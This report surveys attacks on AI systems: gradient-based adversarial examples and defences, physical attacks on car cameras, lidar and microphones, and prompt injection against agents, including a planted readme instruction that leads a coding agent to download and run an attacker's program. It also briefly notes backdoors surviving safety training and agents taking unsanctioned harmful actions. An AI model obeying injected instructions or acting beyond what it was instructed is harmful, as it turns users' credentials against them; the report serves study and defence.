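# Attack surfaces of perception, generative and agentic AI systems: adversarial examples, jailbreaks, prompt injection and tool-use authorisation

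## Three kinds of AI system and what an attacker can reach in each

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is usually ordinary software containing a machine-learning model, a mathematical function whose numerical settings, called parameters, are learned from data rather than set by rules a programmer wrote. The function gives an output for any input, including inputs nobody anticipated during training, and an attacker can search for those. The field that studies these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that widely used learning algorithms have no known security proofs comparable to those in modern cryptography. Most defences are therefore trusted because they seem to work, and a new attack can overturn them.

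How much an attacker gains depends on the kind of system. A perception model turns sensor data such as images, sound or lidar points (distances measured by laser) into labels, positions or words. A generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, produces text, images or sound. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until a task is done.

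### From a camera frame to a label

A car's forward camera converts the light that reaches it into frames, each a grid of numbers, typically three per pixel. A model called a classifier takes these numbers, computes a score for each class in a fixed list, such as stop sign or speed-limit sign, and outputs the class with the highest score as the label. Other software then uses the label, for instance to decide whether to brake.

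Developers trained the classifier on many correctly labelled images, adjusting its parameters until its scores matched the labels. This training sets boundaries between the labels in the space of all possible images, but nothing guarantees that the boundaries run where a person would draw them. Adversarial examples are inputs altered on purpose to exploit this mismatch, so that a model gives a wrong output while people still read the input correctly. Vassilev and colleagues list stop signs that a model misclassified as speed-limit signs among the well-known cases.

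The attacker may never touch a computer, since anyone who can alter the sign can alter the input. But the most the attacker can get from the model is the wrong entry from a fixed list, and the damage depends on what the car does with that entry.

### From a typed question to a reply

Vassilev and colleagues illustrate a chatbot with a financial assistant. A user asks for the first-quarter 2020 net income of a company called ACME. The software places the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, before the question. In this example, the instructions are to be a helpful financial assistant and to be concise. The software also searches a store of documents and adds what it finds, such as ACME's announcement of its results. It then splits all of this into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context is the whole sequence of tokens that the model reads before it produces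 its next output.

The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the context. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the reply is complete. In this case, the reply is $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year earlier. When the user then asks about "their" operating cash flow, the context also includes the first question and its answer, which the model uses to identify whose cash flow the user means.

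The developer first trains such a model to predict the next token in a very large amount of internet text, then trains it on ideal answers, and then adjusts it based on which answers people prefer. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It does not necessarily remove what the model learned from the internet, so refusal is a learned tendency and is not guaranteed. Jailbreaks work against that tendency. They are inputs by which a user gets the model to break rules that its developer trained or instructed it to follow.

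The context is also vulnerable because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents all arrive in one stream of tokens, with no separate channel for commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text that someone typed into a web form. In prompt injection, the language-model version, a third party makes the model act against its user or operator by placing instructions in material that the model reads. Anyone who can edit one document in the financial assistant's store can try this.

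The output is still text, and a person usually reads it before anything happens. Some applications insert the reply directly into a web page or a command without anyone reading it first.

### From a request to a series of tool calls

Agents routinely act on a model's output without a person in between. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant with web access and a command line. A user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up on the local machine. The model receives the request and a description of the tools it may use, then outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, such as fetching a certain web page. The surrounding software executes the call and appends the result to the context. The model reads the longer context and produces a call to copy a project's files, then another to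 run the project's setup program. This agent loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing the call and updating the state ends when the goal is met, the budget runs out or the model refuses to continue.

The model only produces tokens. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out actions using whatever credentials it has been given. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore treats the model, the harness, the environment in which the actions have their effects, and the user or institution that delegates authority as a single unit of analysis. The same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another. How well a model reasons also doesn't determine how much authority it has, so even a weak model may hold broad credentials.

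In Dehghantanha's scenario, the attacker writes an instruction into the readme file of a project that the assistant might pick, without ever talking to the assistant. The instruction enters the context in the middle of the task, and the next tool call may download and run the attacker's program. Every turn of the loop can bring in unvetted material and change something outside the model. Where several agents work together, each also takes in the others' output.

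### Attack surface and threat model

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or extract something from it. In its glossary, NIST places these points on the system's boundary. That boundary is easy to draw around a camera and its classifier, but much harder around an agent that browses the web.

| System | What an outsider may reach | What comes out | What acts on the output |
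|---|---|---|---|
| Perception model | The scene in front of the sensor, the sensor signal, the query interface if the model is online | A label, a position, a word | Fixed software, such as a braking controller |
| Chatbot | The user's message, documents and web pages that enter the context | Text, images, sound | Usually a person |
| Agent | The same as for a chatbot, plus tool results, stored memory, plug-ins and messages from other agents | Tool calls | The harness, with the credentials it holds |

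Dehghantanha lists ten attack surfaces for agents, while *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists twelve for robots and similar machines. Much of the difference comes from how finely each list divides the surfaces, so the counts matter less than what the lists include. The list of twelve includes raw sensor signals alongside context, memory and tool interfaces, because a robot with a language model inside has the weaknesses of both its camera and the agent. Listing a surface does not prove that anyone has carried out the attack, so *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) analyses documented threats separately from attacks that researchers have demonstrated on agents.

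Whether a given point of attack matters depends on the attacker. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. Attacks are usually classified by the attacker's knowledge, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the model's parameters, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case.

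The same taxonomy distinguishes four attacker capabilities for generative systems. Query access means sending the model messages. Resource control means changing a document or web page that the model will read, and the readme attack needed nothing more. The other two are control of the training data and control of the model itself, for example through openly released parameters. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds persistence to the usual list, since an attacker who can return over many sessions has more options than one who can send only a single message.

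A claim that a defence works means little unless the reader knows which attackers it works against. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 published systems through which users grant permissions to agents, and found that six gave no threat model.

### What an attack violates

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the property the attacker breaks. An availability attack keeps legitimate users from getting timely service. For example, an instruction planted in a web page can make a chatbot carry out a long, pointless task before it answers. An integrity attack makes the system work against its purpose, as with the misread stop sign. A privacy attack extracts restricted information, as when a planted instruction makes an email assistant forward messages to the attacker's inbox.

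These three classes follow the older scheme of computer security, where the third is called confidentiality. The fourth class, misuse, appears only in the generative half of the taxonomy. In misuse, the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner placed on its output, for example to obtain instructions for something dangerous. The attacker is the system's user and gets the output they wanted, while the people harmed may have no connection with the system.

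The classes overlap (the forwarded email is an integrity violation as well) and they are silent about scale. Suppose that a planted sentence makes a chatbot give a false summary, and that a similar sentence makes an agent run a hostile program. Both count as integrity violations. The first may cost its reader a bad decision, the second may cost a company its servers. So a comparison across the three kinds of system has to put four questions to every attack:

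1. Who is the attacker: the user, a third party whose material the system takes in, a supplier, or nobody?
2. Where does the input enter?
3. Which property does the attack violate?
4. What can the output do before anyone checks it?

The answer to the first question may be "nobody". NIST's January 2026 announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, lists among the risks of agents that a model may take harmful actions without any adversarial input. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defined such events separately. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the definition covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. It excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because those count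 as instructed.

### Where the three-way division comes from

The division into perception, generative and agentic AI comes more from industry talks than from security research. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, told the CES trade show that AI had started with perception and moved on to generation. NVIDIA's published account called the next era "physical AI". By March, according to BizTech Magazine (2025), his sequence ran from "perceptive" to generative to agentic AI, with physical AI still to come. As history this is a sales pitch, and it wrongly implies that each kind replaces the one before. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in the same month that most industrial applications still used the older, predictive kind. The division is more useful for sorting systems by what their output can do than for describing their history.

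NIST's 2025 taxonomy divides AI into predictive and generative systems. Predictive AI is broader than perception and includes spam filters, malware detectors and, in the examples in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the screening of résumés and loan applications. NIST covers agents in a short section under generative AI, reasoning that they are open to the same attacks as the models inside them and that their tools create additional risks. Dehghantanha goes further, claiming that agents have a "qualitatively different attack surface".

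The readme attack partly supports both views. Its technique would work equally well on the financial assistant's document store, so the 2025 taxonomy is right about inheritance. But a chatbot that gives a single reply has no command line for the attacker to use, and no series of tool results through which one planted sentence can lead to the next. NIST has since moved towards treating agents separately. Its later project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as distinct use cases, and NIST (2026) plans a separate volume for them.

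That NIST project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", so an "SI agent" in a recent government text is an AI agent.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The terms for attacks through text are less settled. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks by the user "direct prompting attacks". They include jailbreaks in this category, and use "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's instructions compete with more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. Dehghantanha classifies jailbreaks as direct prompt injection. Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, objected to mixing the two terms in March 2024 (Willison, 2024). He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application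 that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model. Maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes these definitions.

The rest of this report uses "jailbreak" for hostile text written by the user and "prompt injection" for hostile text that a third party put into material the model reads. Some authors call the latter indirect prompt injection. Willison uses the terms slightly differently, because for him a user who types into an application can also be injecting. The distinction matters in practice because a company can close the account of a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but someone who poisons a web page has no account to close, and the user is often the victim.

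### Attacks before deployment

Some attacks happen before a system is deployed, or aim to steal the model, and these threaten all three kinds of system. An attacker can poison training data, for instance by buying lapsed web domains that a published dataset still points to and changing what they serve. An attacker can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input; Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived later safety training. An attacker can also steal a model, or build a working imitation of it, by sending many queries and studying the answers. Because these threats are common to classifiers, chatbots and agents, the comparison that follows is about attacks on deployed systems. Theft can help with those attacks, since anyone who holds a close copy of a model can prepare white-box attacks on the copy and then try them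 on the original.

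## Adversarial examples: small input changes that cause misclassification

Vassilev and colleagues date adversarial examples against the simple classifiers in spam filters to 2004. The subject grew into a research field after 2013, when two groups independently worked out how to find such inputs by optimisation. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked several widely used types of classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues attacked image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, and the image network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their illustration an ostrich.

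The direction of an input change matters far more than its size, and an attacker can calculate the direction. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise until the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Their adversarial changes were about a sixteenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero.

### The attacker's problem

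Let x be the list of numbers that make up an image, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 for dark to 1 for bright. Let y be the correct label. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the model does on that image, and it is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to raise it, by adding a change d of limited size:

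maximise L(x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

The altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead. By contrast, Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and searched for the smallest change that produced it.

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of a list of changes as a single number. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, so an l∞ bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight brightness steps out of 255. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an l2 bound, the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

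### Following the gradient

A linear classifier shows why small changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the products and a constant, with a positive score meaning "stop sign". A picture scores +0.5, and none of its pixels is at the end of its range. The attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, which is less than three brightness steps. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.5, and the label flips. If the attacker had instead moved each pixel up or down at random by the same amount, the effects would mostly have cancelled, and the score would typically have shifted by about 0.01.

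*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that changing each of an image's n pixels by at most e can move the score by e × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. The same barely visible change to each pixel can therefore move the score further when the image has more pixels.

A neural network has no single weight per pixel, but it does have a gradient, which tells for each pixel how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel got brighter. The same calculation that developers use in training produces it. Goodfellow and colleagues move every pixel by the full amount e in whichever direction raises the loss:

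d = e × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

This is the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient. For a linear classifier with two classes, it finds the worst possible change exactly. One such classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6%, and the method raised it to 99% with e = 0.25. That bound is large, but people can still read the altered digits because MNIST images are almost pure black and white. A small neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong and was very confident in its wrong answers. A change of 0.007 per value was enough to alter the label of a photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection.

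A network's gradient changes as the image changes, so one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel value further than e from the original, the attack sets it back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this method the standard test. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the paper's network, which was trained to resist attacks, kept 56.1% accuracy against the single step and 45.8% against twenty small ones.

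An attack that searches for the input change with the highest loss may get stuck at a much lower local maximum, leading the defender to think the model is safer than it is. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different points, but almost always with about the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The similar losses are decent evidence for this, though they conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

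### Attacks without the parameters

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, so a black-box attacker has to estimate it. If the service returns a confidence score for each label, the attacker can make small changes to the image and use the resulting changes in the scores to approximate the gradient. If the service returns only the label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets a wrong label and alter it in small steps along the decision boundary towards the original picture. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so hiding the parameters gives limited protection unless the operator also limits or monitors queries.

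An image made to fool one model often fools another, a property called transfer, so an attacker may not need to query the target model. Szegedy and colleagues altered images just enough to fool one small digit classifier, then tested them on a similar one. The second classifier got 20.3% of them wrong, and the figure was 6.6% when the two networks swapped roles. Stronger random noise caused no errors. The researchers also found transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data, which rules out the simplest explanation, that each network had memorised quirks of its own training images.

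An attacker who has no stolen copy of the target model can train a substitute model and prepare the attack on that. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that, against this older type of classifier, an attacker who doesn't know the target's decision rule can train the substitute model on substitute data and still evade the target reliably. *Wild Patterns* (2017) explains that the method also works against models that have no usable gradient, such as decision trees.

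Adversarial examples made against a substitute model are much more effective when the substitute closely resembles the target. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 86.0% on examples made against an ordinary network of the same design, and 64.2% on examples made against a separately trained copy with the same hardening. A direct attack of equal strength reduced its accuracy to 50.0%.

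### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear pieces because these are easier to train, but many tiny input changes then add up, as in the 10,000-pixel example. The best evidence is the success of their one-step attack, which treats the network as linear around the image. Plain linear classifiers have the same weakness, which also supports this explanation and counts against earlier speculation that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks was to blame.

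The linearity explanation fits larger input changes less well. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks to resist only the one-step attack at large bounds, the networks resisted that attack but had no resistance to the iterated one. If the loss were close to linear over the whole allowed region, the two attacks would have found nearly the same images, as they often did in the experiments at small bounds.

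The other leading explanation attributes adversarial examples to the patterns a model learns. Training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not people would notice it. Some of these patterns predict well on ordinary images but are so faint that a small change can reverse them. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes them as highly predictive, yet brittle and incomprehensible to people. On this view, the model makes no mistake by the standard it was trained on, because its developers never specified which patterns people rely on.

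This explanation fits the transfer of adversarial examples between models, because separately trained models can pick up the same faint patterns from similar data. It also fits the effects of training a model to resist attacks. If that training forces the model to stop relying on brittle patterns, its accuracy on clean images should fall, and it usually does. The changes needed to fool the model should also start to make sense to people, and *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites several papers that found this. All of this evidence is circumstantial, since a model could lose accuracy under such training for other reasons, such as being too small for a harder task.

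The two accounts are compatible, because a nearly linear model that adds up thousands of weak, brittle patterns would have both problems. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* found no consensus on the explanation in 2021. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the weakness is typical of convolutional networks, a standard design for images, rather than a fault of a few badly trained ones.

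### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence puts the attack inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem with two players, where θ stands for the model's parameters:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the attacked images. In practice, the developer runs the iterated attack on a batch of training images using the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the altered images their original labels. The developer repeats this with each new batch, attacking the updated model each time. With seven attack steps, each adjustment takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

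If the developer could solve the inner problem exactly, and the loss were small even at the worst d, no allowed change could fool the model on the training images. In practice, training only approximates the worst case and doesn't cover other images, so people have measured the model's resistance but not proved it.

Adversarial training requires examples generated by real attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on examples from the one-step attack, which cut its error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%. The model also has to be large enough, because its decision boundary must stay outside a box around each image. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the iterated attack, the networks predicted the same class for every image.

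Researchers compare defences using RobustBench, a public leaderboard from 2020. It reports clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly) and robust accuracy (the share it still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks). For CIFAR-10 with an l∞ bound of 8/255, the figures have changed as follows.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
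|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without a defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, as measured on the leaderboard | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry in a July 2026 analysis | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The last row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed 98 defended models from this category of the leaderboard. None of them dates from after 2024, so someone may have trained a better model since without submitting it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, so the rough level is more reliable than the ranking.

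After more than a decade of work, an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 still defeats the best listed model on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, even though the images are tiny and have only ten possible labels. This figure is optimistic, because measured robust accuracy can only fall as better attacks are found, and attacks designed for a particular defence have broken many that looked strong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

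Bunzel complained that papers on robust models rarely show how much accuracy the defence loses on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary images, about thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best undefended model. That comparison is a bit harsh, since the two models have different designs. When Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points. The gap is wider on harder tasks. On ImageNet, with half the attack bound used for CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models average 77.9% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 91.0% for the best undefended model.

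The protection from adversarial training also weakens quickly as the allowed perturbation grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, compared with 10% for random guessing.

### Randomised smoothing and certified radius

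A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given image, even with attacks not yet invented. Methods that check a network's calculations mathematically can provide certificates, but they are hard to apply to large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved an approach that works with networks of any size because it uses only their outputs.

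The method makes many copies of the image, adds separate random noise to each, and runs the ordinary classifier on them all. It returns the most common label. The noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ.

Take a case with two classes, σ = 0.5 and a top class that wins 90% of the noisy copies. An attacker who adds d to the image shifts the entire cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, in which the boundary between the classes is a flat plane at right angles to d. The top class's share then falls to

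Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖d‖ / σ )

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. Since 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, the share reaches one half, where the label could flip, when ‖d‖ = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Any change with an l2 size below 0.64 leaves the answer as it was. With more than two classes the radius is

R = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

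where p₁ is the probability of the top class and p₂ that of the runner-up. Nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because for any longer d there is some classifier with the same probabilities whose answer would change.

The certified l2 radius of 0.64 is much smaller than the change allowed in the leaderboard's attack. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 change of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An attack of that size might still fail, but the certificate doesn't rule out its success. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of up to just under 3/255 per value. To certify 1.74 with the same noise, the top class would have to win more than 99.9% of the noisy copies.

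More noise gives larger certified radii if the classifier can still recognise the images, but it also obscures detail. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly labelled at an l2 radius of 0.5, using a model with 67% accuracy on unattacked images. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, using a model with 44% accuracy. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by eight brightness steps each.

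The proof also relies on sampling, because nobody can compute the exact share of noisy copies that a network would label a certain way. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies for each certificate, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, so certificates are mainly useful for assessing a model before deployment. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a model that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign can still have a valid certificate for that answer.

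Vassilev and colleagues describe later work that improved accuracy by using an image-generating model to clean the noisy copies before an ordinary classifier labels them. With equal noise on every value, the certified region is still an l2 ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) covers attempts to certify regions of other shapes, as well as several negative results about smoothing.

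### What this threat model assumes

All of these figures depend on knowing the correct label. The tester assumes that the original image's label still applies after the change, which is only reasonable for small changes. Mądry and colleagues give an example where the changes were too large. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel. But an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, which no classifier can label correctly, so the reported accuracy showed only that the attack used in the test was weak.

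Human judgement is also less fixed than the definition implies. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites evidence that images made to fool neural networks also fool people who see them only briefly. The "correct" label is therefore the one a person would give with enough time to look.

The threat model also needs a distance measure that matches what people notice, which l∞ and l2 do poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many values by a lot, but nobody sees a difference. On a small scan, altering a few pixels can turn a 3 into an 8. Attackers also have no reason to keep to a norm, and someone who puts stickers on a road sign ignores it. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred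 images, and none had used optimisation.

These assumptions fit text even less well. A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 8/255, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence or leave it untouched. A chatbot's reply also usually has no single correct label, so anyone measuring an attack first has to decide which replies count as a success.

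## Attacks on cameras, lidar and microphones in the physical world

Someone attacking a car from the roadside can change the scene but cannot directly edit the image data that reaches the model. Printer inks, daylight, distance, viewing angle and the camera's processing all alter the attacker's pattern. Changing an image file by a few brightness steps is often enough to fool a classifier, but in a physical attack a change that small can vanish in sensor noise or when software shrinks the picture to the classifier's input size. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) recall in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that such failures had led some researchers to dismiss the threat of physical attacks.

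### Making a pattern survive the camera

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2017. The attacker picks a distribution T of changes that the picture may undergo, such as tilting, resizing and brightening. The attacker then looks for an altered image x′ that works on average across all of them:

minimise over x′ the average over t from T of L(t(x′), z), while the average distance between t(x′) and t(x) stays below e

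Here t is one such change and z is the wrong label the attacker wants. The attack still follows the gradient, but averages it over many randomly transformed copies. Morgulis and colleagues drew 32 new transformations at every step, so a run of 3,000 steps covered 96,000 of them. The pattern still had to be fairly strong to survive printing. To make it less suspicious, they restricted it to shades of grey, which can pass for wear or sun damage.

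The attacker also has to choose the right distribution of sign sizes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that a camera sees a sign more often at small sizes than at large ones, whereas earlier attacks assumed that every size was equally common. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A car approaching at constant speed records frames at evenly spaced distances, so the number of frames showing the sign at a given size is proportional to 1/s², and the camera sees it at 30 pixels four times as often as at 60.

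### What the attacker has to reach

A sticker requires access to an existing sign. A poster can go anywhere the camera looks, and Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, suggest billboards, the backs of vehicles and clothing. Neither route needs access to the car, although the attacker needs some model to optimise against, usually a substitute. (A sign can also carry written instructions for a robot that a language model controls, but that attack works through the meaning of the words.)

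Attacks that use light leave less evidence. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, describes attacks that project patterns onto roads, vehicles or buildings. One attack projects its pattern only in short bursts to avoid anomaly detection. The attacker needs a clear view of the surface and usually darkness. Lasers and infrared lamps can also disturb a camera, but they are hard to aim at a moving car.

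A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser echo takes to return, about 6.7 billionths of a second per metre. An attacker with a laser of the right wavelength can send a pulse that arrives when an echo would, and the sensor records a point where nothing exists. Enough of these points can look like a vehicle. The attack in *You Can't See Me* (2022) hides real objects by placing false echoes closer than the sensor's minimum operating distance, which removes the genuine echoes. The attacker has to synchronise with the sensor, but manufacturers often publish the rotation speed and firing sequence in datasheets.

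*Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a later removal attack that uses rapid laser pulses and needs no synchronisation. It also describes equipment that injects thousands of false points, and an experiment in which the attacker's and victim's vehicles were both moving. However, Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that attackers can inject points only within a narrow angle, and that false objects within five metres are still difficult to create on modern sensors. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses or mark them so that the sensor can recognise its own.

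Inaudible voice commands exploit the microphone. The attacker multiplies an ultrasonic tone, cos ωt, by 1 + v, where v is the recorded command. People can't hear the result. But a microphone's response is not perfectly linear, so its output also includes a small amount of the squared signal:

[(1 + v) cos ωt]² = ½(1 + v)² + ½(1 + v)² cos 2ωt

The first term on the right contains v itself, at ordinary speech frequencies. The microphone's circuitry filters out the ultrasound and passes the command to the speech recogniser. The attacker needs an ultrasonic loudspeaker near the device, but no access to its software. The recogniser transcribes the command correctly, so training it to resist adversarial examples would not help. A defence has to work at the microphone or check who is speaking.

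Sound at the right frequency can also blur a camera's image by shaking the motion sensors that stabilise it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an attack in which a printed patch takes effect only when such a sound plays. These attacks need close range and precise alignment, and a different sensor mounting or background noise can defeat them.

### Tests on production cars

Morgulis and colleagues at the car-electronics supplier Harman claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. They altered speed-limit signs to fool classifiers they had trained on German signs. They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work on a real car, so they first screened about 1,500 designs. They displayed each one on a television, photographed it from various angles at 7 to 15 metres, and ran a different classifier on the photographs. About 100 designs fooled this classifier from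 more than 90% of the positions at which it read the unaltered sign correctly.

The researchers chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. That is impressive for an attack made without access to the car's model, but the rate covers only the most promising designs on a single car. The researchers also counted it as a success when the recognition system froze for about a minute.

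*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports tests on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. The researchers name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not disclose which four they used. They rebuilt three published hiding attacks, which use stickers to make a system miss a sign, and prepared each against two academic detectors. They then drove each car at 5 mph past altered STOP or 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park, three times per set-up. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

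The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 attack set-ups, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for the same attacks when transferred to other models.

| Car and function | Still remembers a sign 60 seconds after it disappears | Attack set-ups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
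| C1, STOP | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, STOP | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The academic results also poorly predicted which attack would work. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, even though it had previously fooled a car of an unknown model. Another attack, with a published rate of 18.9%, defeated C2's STOP function every time when prepared against one of the two detectors.

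Wang, Xie and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as being there. Because such a car stores a sign after a single detection, a hiding attack has to succeed during the entire approach, while an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, has to succeed only once.

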